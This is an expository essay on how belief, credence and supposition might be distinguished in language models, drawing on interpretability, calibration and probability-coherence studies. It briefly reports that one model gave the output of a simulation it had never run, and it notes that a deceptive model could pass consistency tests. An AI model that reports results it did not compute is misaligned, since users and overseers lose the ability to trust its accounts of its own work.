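# Belief, high credence and supposition in machines: what internal operations each requires

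## Three attitudes to one proposition, and what could tell them apart in a machine

Belief, credence and supposition are three attitudes a person can take to the same claim. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed takes it to be closed. Someone with a high credence that it is closed thinks this likely, to some particular degree, and someone who supposes that it is closed adopts the claim temporarily to see what would follow. Philosophers drew these distinctions for human thinkers, but they now matter for computers too, because researchers can identify some of the claims that a language model (a program that learns to predict text, like those behind chatbots) represents as it runs, and want to know which of them the model takes to be true.

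Consider a program that plans delivery routes across a river. The tunnel always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes when it is open, but a van that finds it closed has to turn back and needs 40 minutes in all.

If the planner believes that the bridge is closed, it removes the bridge from its map and sends every van through the tunnel. It keeps doing so the next day without being told again. It tells any driver who asks that the bridge is closed, and if it receives a report of a van driving across, it has to resolve the conflict.

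A planner with a mere credence that the bridge is closed keeps the bridge on its map and assigns the closure a probability, c. The expected time by the bridge is 10(1 − c) + 40c, or 10 + 30c minutes, which beats the tunnel as long as c is below one third, so the van takes the bridge at 0.3 and the tunnel at 0.4. The cut-off depends on the stakes. If a wasted trip to the bridge took 110 minutes, a credence of just over 0.1 would be enough to send the van through the tunnel.

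Now a dispatcher asks how long the noon delivery would take if the bridge were closed. The planner removes the bridge from a working copy of the map, finds the tunnel route, and answers that the trip would take 20 minutes. It then discards the copy, and the next van still goes over the bridge.

These planners can be indistinguishable on a single query. One with a credence of 0.4 picks the same tunnel as one that has removed the bridge from its map, and during the dispatcher's what-if query, the working map has the same links as the believer's map. They differ in what put the closure there, which other processes can consult it, and how long it stays.

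A proposition is what a declarative sentence says, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a way of holding a proposition, such as believing, doubting, wanting or supposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard sense of belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case. Belief in this sense is all-or-nothing, without the hesitation of the everyday "I believe so", and most of what people believe is not on their minds at any given moment. Credence is a degree of confidence, usually expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A common way to measure it is by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times likelier to be open than closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open. To suppose a proposition is to adopt it temporarily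 as a premise. At the end, the reasoner drops the premise, a step called discharge, and keeps only a conditional, such as "if the bridge is closed, the trip takes 20 minutes".

### Finding a content without finding the attitude

David Chalmers (2025) describes the machine version of this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Much research on the insides of AI systems looks for concepts, but Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding a whole proposition is not enough either. If a system represents the proposition that Australians are unsuccessful, that could be part of its model of the world, one of its goals, a claim it gives a certain probability, or the "if" part of a piece of hypothetical reasoning.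 Finding "the bridge is closed" inside the route planner leaves the same options open.

Chalmers calls the remedy propositional interpretability, which means explaining what a system does by its attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is a "thought logging" system that would take the full computational description of an AI system and print a running list of its attitudes. His sample log, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning, then a judgment, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. Each entry gives both the type of attitude and its content. David Lewis proposed a similar format in 1974 for a man called Karl, with slots for the time, the proposition, and the degree to which Karl believes or desires it. Lewis hoped that belief and desire would be enough to define the other attitudes. Supposition is hard to define this way, because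 the dispatcher's question changes neither how likely the planner thinks the closure is nor how much it wants one. Chalmers would leave room in the log for further attitudes.

Chalmers also wants to keep the project separate from the dispute over whether machines have minds. A thermostat has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but in some sense it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and Chalmers counts such states as "generalized" propositional attitudes. His later work uses the term "quasi-belief" for whatever makes a system interpretable as a believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a chat program of the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Including such simple systems causes little difficulty for telling belief from supposition, because the two attitudes differ in what a system does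 with a content, and that difference can be studied even when it is doubtful that the system has a mind.

Where to look for an attitude in a machine depends on whether the attitude is *occurrent* (active now) or *dispositional* (stored). A sleeping person believes dispositionally that Paris is the capital of France, while someone now judging that France has won more medals than Australia is in an occurrent state. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks. Dispositional attitudes would be in the weights, the lasting parameters set by training, and occurrent ones would be in the activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the same distinction against a sceptical argument. Grace Helton has argued that a state that cannot change in response to evidence is not a belief, and a chatbot's weights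 do not change while people talk to it. But its activations do, so a model could have occurrent beliefs even if nothing in its weights qualified as a belief.

However, the mapping does not distinguish beliefs from suppositions. A supposition lasts only as long as the reasoning that needs it, so we would expect to find it in activations. But a model that has just read a news report of the closure also holds that information only in activations, and it might well believe it.

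### Three views of what makes a state a belief

How much the inside of a system matters depends on what belief is, and philosophers of mind have three main answers.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a stored representation of it that plays a certain role. Jerry Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". The encyclopedia's example is a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O and looks it up when someone asks what water consists of. The system must also be ready to use the sentence in drawing conclusions and working out how to achieve its goals. Philosophers say, metaphorically, that a representation with this role is in the "belief box". For a representationalist, then, whether the planner believes in the closure is a question about which internal processes write, read and erase the representation.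 A supposition would be a representation with the same content that is written, read and erased differently.

This view has trouble with the number of beliefs people have. People believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on, and nobody stores a sentence for each. The usual reply is that such beliefs are implicit, meaning that they follow quickly from something that is stored. Others think that some representations are more like maps, where moving one mountain immediately changes its distance from everything else. The planner's map is of this kind. An investigator who searched it for a separate entry for "the tunnel is now the fastest way to the hospital" would find none, but would be wrong to conclude that the planner lacked that information.

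Dispositionalists regard a believer's inner arrangement as incidental. In the encyclopedia's example, an alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every respect like someone who believes that a field goal is worth three points. It seems natural to credit him with the belief without looking inside his head. On Robert Stalnaker's formulation, someone who believes that P is inclined to do whatever would generally get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Critics point out that behaviour is not a reliable guide to any one belief. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason never to show it. More recent dispositionalists therefore count other mental states and private episodes, such as unspoken surprise, alongside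 behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to conscious experience, so on his version a machine without consciousness could be at best a borderline believer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*.

A dispositionalist can still ask which operations would sustain the dispositions. To be disposed to avoid the bridge next week, a planner needs something that lasts until then. To be disposed to react to a report that a van has driven across, it has to compare the report with whatever stands in for the closure. On this view, the planner is a believer because of its dispositions, and quite different machinery could sustain them as well. We can conceive of Rudolfo with nothing in his head, but a route planner can't be built without some internal machinery.

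Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. The belief that a hurricane may be coming shows what these acts have in common, which no description of her body would. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess computer has beliefs by this test. But he also requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a mechanism does. This excludes thermometers and might well exclude a simple route planner, since its engineers can predict its behaviour from its code. Two interpretations may also be equally good. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that a thought log would then have no unique set of attitudes to record.

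Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this way of thinking into an experiment. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment scored higher. For every case they put 16 questions to the model, three asking how likely the answer was and 13 asking for a decision. They then tested whether a single number z per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. The formula for decisions was deliberately rigid:

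logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. A higher z can only make a "yes" more likely, and given z, the answers have no further connection with one another.

This worked well for the most capable models. When the experimenters estimated z from the probability questions alone and used it to predict the decisions, or the reverse, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often shifted their cut-off when the same choice was presented as a bet, a pair of penalties for errors or a probability threshold.

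An interpretationist can take this as good evidence that the strong models have degrees of belief about such cases. But it does not show which internal operations produce the answers, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A model might compute one estimate and use it for every question, or it might produce matching answers through separate computations. The result is also little evidence about whether these models keep supposition apart from belief. In one Werewolf question, the experimenters asked the model how it would vote if this were the last round of the game, but they took the answer as a sign of how likely the model thought the player was to be the werewolf. They did not check whether the model kept the imagined last round apart from the facts of the game.

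The study also complicates the question of who holds the belief, because some of what looks like a model's opinion belongs to one run of it. The experimenters had two of the models write several stretches of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. This result fits the idea of occurrent states forming on top of a shared store.

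The three views nearly converge on one kind of system, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call "language agents". These surround a language model with ordinary software for memory and planning. In a simulated town called Smallville, the software writes each agent's observations into a file as English sentences, picks out the important and relevant ones, and passes them to the language model, which drafts the next day's plan. One agent whose file contained the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. The best candidate for a belief that P, in these agents, is a sentence in the file saying that P, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". An observer can therefore identify the attitude from the wording of the entry, and the surrounding program makes that wording affect what the agent does.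 This method isn't available for a language model alone, because it has no such file.

Functionalism, which philosophers have combined with each of the three views, holds that a mental state is the kind it is because of its typical causes and effects. That idea remains useful for a bare model. The encyclopedia lists the causal links most often given for belief: perception and inference from other beliefs produce it, it joins with desires to produce intentions, and it leads to sincere assertion. Supposition shares the inferential link and lacks most of the others. The planner can suppose the bridge is closed without anyone having seen a barrier, no van changes course because of the supposition, and the planner should not announce the closure to drivers. Supposition is also held to a different standard, since a planner that supposes an open bridge is closed has made no mistake, whereas one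 that believes it is closed has.

### Looking inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a small network then processes each vector further. Every layer adds its results to the vector it received. The running total at each token is called the residual stream, and researchers most often look there for represented content. From the last token's final vector, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

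In "Suppose the bridge is closed", the vector at "closed" can take in information from "Suppose", so the residual stream could hold both the content and a sign that it is a supposition. But attention reaches only backwards, so if the text later continues "in fact it is open", the vectors at the earlier words stay as they were. A transformer has no separate working copy for the supposition that it could discard, so it has to give those vectors less weight when it processes later tokens.

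Researchers study these vectors mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change part of the activations, or replace it with activations from another input, to see what that part causes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) match probes to the condition that a state must carry information about the thing it represents, and interventions to the condition that the system must use that information. Most theories of representation require both.

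The standard demonstration is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Their probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, that alone does not show that the network keeps track of the board. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the position from that list. So the experimenters edited the activations to change a square's colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

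Together these results make a good case that the network represents board positions and relies on them, although later work suggests that it does so through a collection of local rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. The results don't help distinguish belief from supposition, because Othello-GPT uses board positions only to predict the next move in the current game. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plays out possible continuations, as a person does when thinking "suppose I go there". To tell the attitudes apart, a researcher needs a system that uses the same content in more than one way.

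Work on factual knowledge in larger models faces a related difficulty. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues traced a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to activity in its middle layers, then altered weights there so that the model put the tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it, which is some evidence of a belief. But a prompt about a tower in Rome did not bring up the Eiffel Tower, although one would expect it to if the model had taken the new location to be a fact. In his review of the methods in use at the start of 2025, Chalmers says that nearly all of them are weak on attitudes. Probes and edits found belief-like contents, but it was unclear how to extend these methods to probabilities or goals.

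Goldstein and Levinstein are hopeful that better access to activations will close this gap. Nobody can inspect a brain as completely as a language model, so they think a representationalist should in time be able to see what role each representation plays. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that probes are too coarse for this, even when researchers apply the criteria for belief that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed. Their example is acceptance, the attitude of someone who treats a claim as settled for the task at hand without necessarily believing it. Like a belief, an accepted claim guides behaviour, turns up across topics and fits with other claims, so a probe could respond to both in the same way. But belief follows the evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with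 what is at stake.

That objection counts against inferring an attitude from a single snapshot. It is weaker against interventions, which an experimenter can repeat while changing the evidence, the stakes or the task. If altering the state that encodes "the bridge is closed" changes the model's answer to a what-if question but not the directions it gives the next driver, the state is behaving like a supposition. The experimenter learns this from the mechanism and the behaviour together.

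## Credence: what a system needs in order to have degrees of confidence

The route planner used its credence of 0.3 that the bridge was closed to choose a route. That use alone does not make the number a credence, because an engineer who disliked the bridge could have typed in 0.3 as a penalty, and the vans would have taken the same road. The number counts as the planner's confidence that the bridge was closed only because of the other things the planner does with it.

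To have a degree of confidence that the bridge is closed, the planner has to attach a number to that proposition, so that "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge isn't open" get the same value. The number has to fit the planner's confidence in related propositions, such as that the bridge and the tunnel are both closed. The planner has to update the number when evidence comes in and use it in every decision that depends on whether the bridge is closed, including whether to warn a driver. It doesn't have to store a number for each proposition, because it could work one out on request from a model of the road network.

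### The rules a credence should follow

Bayesian epistemology, which treats confidence as probability, makes these requirements exact. A function P assigns each proposition a number, and three axioms constrain it:

- P(p) ≥ 0 for every proposition p.
- P(p) = 1 if p is a logical truth.
- P(p or q) = P(p) + P(q) if p and q cannot both be true.

It follows that P(p) + P(not-p) = 1, and that a proposition is never more probable than anything that follows from it. A planner with a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed should have a credence of 0.7 that it is open, and at most 0.3 that the bridge and the tunnel are both closed.

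The best-known argument for these axioms uses the betting measure of credence, with tickets that pay 1 if a proposition is true. A system that prices p at 0.90 and not-p at 0.30 will pay 1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one of them wins, so the system gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not p is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a set of prices if and only if no probability function fits them all.

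The sure loss matters because it shows that the system's prices for related tickets conflict, even though an agent could refuse to bet and a language model has no money to lose. It also provides a measure of how badly the prices conflict. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per unit staked, and prove that it equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. For prices of 0.90 and 0.30 that profit is 0.10, since the nearest coherent prices are 0.80 and 0.20.

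The axioms govern credences at one moment. Conditionalization governs change: on learning e, a system replaces each P(q) by P(q given e), which is P(q and e) / P(e). Suppose a traffic camera shows an empty bridge, and that it does so 90 percent of the time when the bridge is closed and 20 percent of the time when it is open. The planner expected an empty picture with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Its new credence in the closure is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and the vans switch to the tunnel. If the picture is blurred and the planner is only 80 percent sure that the bridge is empty, a rule due to Richard Jeffrey averages the two possible results, 0.66 for an empty bridge and 0.05 for a busy one, and gives 0.54. (A planner that merely supposes the bridge is empty can use the same conditional probability, but it keeps its old credence of 0.3.)

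Choices bring in utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome would be. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s),

summed over the possible states s of the world, and the rule is to pick the action for which this is highest. Credences and utilities do separate jobs here. If a wasted trip becomes more costly, u changes and P should not, and a decision about sending out a repair crew should use the same P with a different u. The engineer's bridge penalty would fail this test.

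No person fully meets these standards. Bryan Wilder, who ran the 16-question study with Smolin, argues in a post on "LLM psychology" that some standard of rationality is still unavoidable, because any behaviour can be made to look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. Researchers can measure how far a system departs from the standard, and in what pattern.

### Why a next-token probability is not yet a credence

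A language model's next-token probabilities apply to strings of words and mix confidence about the world with expectations about wording, so they can't be read directly as credences. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at 0.6 and "the" at 0.2. The remaining 0.4 need not reflect doubt about the capital, since "the" could begin "the city of Canberra", which is just as correct. Similarly, a high probability for "flat" after "Members of the society insist that the Earth is" reflects what such people say.

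An obvious repair is to ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, go through several versions of this idea, using the question whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Taking the probability of "Yes" alone leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens leaves a total for yes and no that falls short of 1, because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The natural next step is to divide:

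credence in p = Y / (Y + N),

where Y and N are the total probabilities of affirmative and negative tokens. Keeling and Street object that this discards "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. If "Yes" has 70 percent and "probably" 12, nobody knows how to combine them into one number. And whatever the formula, the result changes when the same question comes in different words.

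The problem with "probably" seems manageable, since an experimenter can tell the model to answer only yes or no. Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because a credence is supposed to attach to what the words express. Still, people's survey answers also shift with phrasing, and we don't conclude that they have no opinions. Experiments can test whether the shifts are small scatter around a stable value or a sign that there is no such value.

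### Four measures and what they miss

Researchers use three other measures besides token probabilities: agreement between samples, stated confidence and internal probes.

Researchers measure agreement by putting the same question to a model many times and counting how often the most common answer comes up. If 95 of 100 answers are "David Fincher", the inferred confidence is 95 percent. This method handles paraphrase well, as long as someone sorts the answers by meaning. However, it measures how often the model picks an answer, which can differ from how confident it is. For example, a person who thinks a bridge is 60 percent likely to be open might say "open" every time anyone asks, and the method would put their confidence at 100 percent.

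Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting T that users choose. The software turns the model's raw score x for each token into a probability proportional to e^(x/T), so raising T spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. Keeling and Street ask how the spread of answers could show a model's credence when a user can change that spread by changing T. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), agreement between a forecasting model's answers fell from 66 percent at T = 0.2 to 30 percent at T = 2.0. Up to T = 1.6, though, accuracy held at about 37 percent, and the confidence that the model stated in words stayed near 50 percent. The objection is therefore much stronger against agreement than against stated confidence. To address it, Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, normally 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens.

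They object to stated confidence because the model draws its answer by chance, so any one report might have come out differently. This shows only that the reports are noisy, and the noise can be small. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B each of their questions five times at temperature 1, 95 percent of the answers were identical on all five passes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids the draw by taking the model's probabilities for the ten digits that could follow "0." and computing the average.

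When a model states its confidence, it may only be reproducing the numbers people tend to write. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave top confidence on 97.7 percent of questions but got 57.2 percent right. The study scored several measures by how often they rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.554, and a measure computed from token probabilities scored 0.701. A probe on the activations scored 0.805, and 0.837 in a middle layer, so the activations held information about the model's likely errors that its stated numbers left out. Agreement over ten samples scored 0.999, but that measure apparently counts how many samples were correct. This requires the answer key, so it can't measure the model's confidence.

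Probes have the same drawback here as with Othello-GPT. Researchers train them on which answers were right, so a probe may pick up signs of difficulty that the model never uses.

No measure is best in every case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions and found that correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated confidence, and 0.19 with the probability the model gave to "True" when shown its own answer. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. The best measure can also depend on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. In tests of models that handle images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that token probability was the best calibrated measure in 13 of 16 settings without written reasoning, while agreement was the best in 13 of 16 with it. This is probably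 because a model that has just argued for an answer is almost certain to write that answer, even if it could easily have produced a different argument and reached a different answer. Only repeated runs show how much its arguments vary.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

These doubts about measurement are part of a larger argument by Keeling and Street. They claim that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, and that it is plausible but unproven that the models have credences. They also claim that even if the models do have them, the usual measurements may not track them.

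Keeling and Street support the claim about meaning by pointing to researchers' stated aims. Many researchers want honest models, and say that a model which merely imitated a well-calibrated person would not be honest. That concern makes sense only if the model has a real confidence for the number it reports to match. Keeling and Street add that these researchers mean inner states that cause behaviour, since a researcher who used "credence" as shorthand for a pattern of choices would offer choices as evidence. This was a fair description of the field in 2024, but it fits less well now that Smolin and Wilder, among others, collect choices and describe what they infer from them as a quantity that predicts behaviour.

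The argument that models have credences would be an inference to the best explanation. For example, degrees of confidence about where things are might explain how a model finds its way around a simulated space. Keeling and Street reply that the model might equally rely on statistical patterns in language. They also note that probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but that this would be possible even if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with truth. A state that distinguishes true statements from false ones also need not come in degrees, as credences do. Their verdict of "inconclusive" still seems right about the internal states of these systems, though there is now much more evidence about their behaviour.

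### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A system is calibrated if about 80 percent of the propositions to which it gives 80 percent confidence are true, and likewise for other values. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which they compute by sorting answers into bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The Brier score, also common, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

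Models are often overconfident. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence accordingly.

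Training can fix much of this. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training that penalised confident errors cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358. According to the paper, the model already had a usable signal about its own errors, and training improved how it put that signal into words. The high probe scores for Gemma fit this explanation.

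Calibration is weak evidence of credence, though. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no information about tomorrow in particular. A system can also give calibrated answers to one form of question that conflict with its answers to another form.

### Do they fit together?

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for such conflicts in the simplest case, a statement and its negation. They took 160 short texts, each of which fell under exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether a given label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sums were off by 0.064 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, they were off by 0.122 when the model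 stated a probability and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues used the probabilities of its first token. The first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

The two measures of Qwen also erred in opposite directions. Its stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 on average, and its token probabilities to about 0.74. If both measured the same underlying credence, at least one was badly distorted.

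Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, putting each question in a fresh session. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833. Incoherence, measured as the profit a bookmaker could guarantee per unit staked, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' forecasts were about equally accurate, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant remarks, even one about a phone battery being at 70 percent, increased the incoherence, some of them about tenfold. But when GPT-OSS-120B was asked all 14 questions about a stock at once, its incoherence almost vanished.

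Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events. For nearly every basic rule of probability tested, three models broke the rule in more than half of the cases when the questions were asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared between conversations. The better results within one conversation may not reflect any settled confidence, since a model that can see it has just written 0.9 for p can write 0.1 for not-p by subtraction.

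Separate sessions are therefore the harder test, and the strongest models of late 2026 do well on at least one version of it. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X given z).

For example, X might be that a reported claim is true, and z whether its source is careful or careless, which the model has to judge from the source's record. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared the direct answer for X with the one computed from the parts. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly every model got the items that were plain calculations right. Other items gave the evidence only in words such as "usually", and GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly coherent on these too.

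Potash also addressed the problem of paraphrase that worried Keeling and Street. He asked some questions in three wordings and separated the part of each discrepancy that varied with the wording from the part that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 in log-odds. GLM's persistent part was 0.11. Most of its discrepancy varied with the wording, and averaging over wordings would remove much of that variation. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28, so its judgments conflicted regardless of wording. Within every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, though some of that link is automatic because two conflicting answers cannot both be right.

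### Do they follow the evidence?

Under Bayes' theorem, evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each, so the change in log-odds should equal the log of that ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) computed both quantities from models' token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* The models had not been trained as chatbots and had up to about 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one example, the evidence was "I prefer reading social observers" and the two hypotheses were that the speaker's favourite author was Shakespeare and that it was Jane Austen.

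The expected and actual changes correlated in every model, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters, and the correlation rose steeply with size. But every model shifted too little. In the models for which Imran and colleagues list figures, the shift was 30 to 48 percent of what the theorem requires. They caution that token probabilities may not reflect the states that guide action. This design also calls for caution because the probability that an imagined speaker will write "Jane Austen" is a prediction about a text, and may involve no opinion about anything outside it.

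Filbry and colleagues asked models to state their probabilities instead. They created worlds of fictional proteins, gave each model the starting probabilities and the exact chances of every test result, and asked which of eight protein classes a sample belonged to as results came in. Every model strayed far from the correct answer after a few results when it couldn't reason in writing, but recent models were almost exactly right when they could. When the problem had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the mathematics properly and then reported the output of a simulation it had never run. Once it had access to Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its answers matched those of an ideal reasoner.

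This is impressive calculation, but a student can work out a posterior probability on paper without being that confident of anything. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing the model's own opinions with a game of 20 questions, in which they derived the correct update from the model's judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

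Models update less reliably when the numbers aren't laid out for them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence, when it should have had no effect. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated in roughly the Bayesian way at first but got worse as the interaction went on. Models' credences can also drift without any evidence. A Bayesian's present credence should equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities. For the planner and its camera, 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 gives the original 0.3. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments with simulated data in which language models violated this condition.

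### Do they guide choices?

A system could state sensible probabilities and ignore them when it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this without assuming they knew what the models valued. They gave four models 200 cases in each of four medical tasks. In one conversation a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

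If a model acts on the probability it states, that probability should reflect all the information the model has about the patient that bears on the choice. Someone who knows the probability should then learn nothing more about the patient's real condition from seeing the choice. But in all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice carried information about the patient's condition that the stated probability left out. The amount was mostly small. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

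As the stated probability of illness rises, choices should also shift steadily towards treating the patient as ill. They clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. Smolin and Wilder got a similar result in their three domains. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90 percent as well as an estimate drawn from all the remaining responses. This is a good reply to Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence, at least for decisions of this kind, because the number is closely tied to what the model does, whatever it measures.

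Passing such tests does not prove that a model has the credence it states, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a capable enough deceiver could also pass them. They also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed a version of the law that Potash used, and found that models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A stated probability can therefore guide a model's choices without being consistent with the model's other probabilities, so an investigator has to test for the two separately.

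## Belief: what it adds to high credence

Suppose the planner's credence that the bridge is closed rises from 0.3 to 0.99. Every van now takes the tunnel, as it would if the planner had removed the bridge from its map. Philosophers disagree about whether the planner already believes that the bridge is closed. If it does, measuring a system's credences is enough to find its beliefs. Otherwise, something else has to happen inside the system to turn high credence into belief.

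The simplest position is that belief adds nothing to high credence. According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, to believe p is to have a credence in p at or above some threshold, such as 0.95. Philosophers also use the name for the claim that people ought to believe whatever they rationally hold with high credence. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), uses the name only for this second claim and calls the first the "threshold view".

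An engineer would need to add only a threshold reader to make the planner a Lockean believer. The reader compares a credence with 0.95 and returns "believed" or "not believed". It does not change the credence, and the route calculation can run without its output.

### The lottery and the preface

A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Anyone who knows this should have a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, and the same for every other ticket. If belief is a credence of at least 0.95, they should believe of each ticket that it will lose. Many philosophers also accept a closure principle for rational belief: someone who should believe p and should believe q should believe that p and q are both true. By repeated use of this principle, they should believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, which contradicts the known fact that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because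 for any threshold t below 1, a lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the same contradiction.

In the preface paradox, an author has researched a book carefully and believes every claim in it. Suppose the book makes 14 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.95 in each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.95 to the 14th power, or about 0.49. The book is therefore slightly more likely than not to contain a mistake, and the author might say so in the preface. Yet by closure the author should also believe the single claim that all 14 are true.

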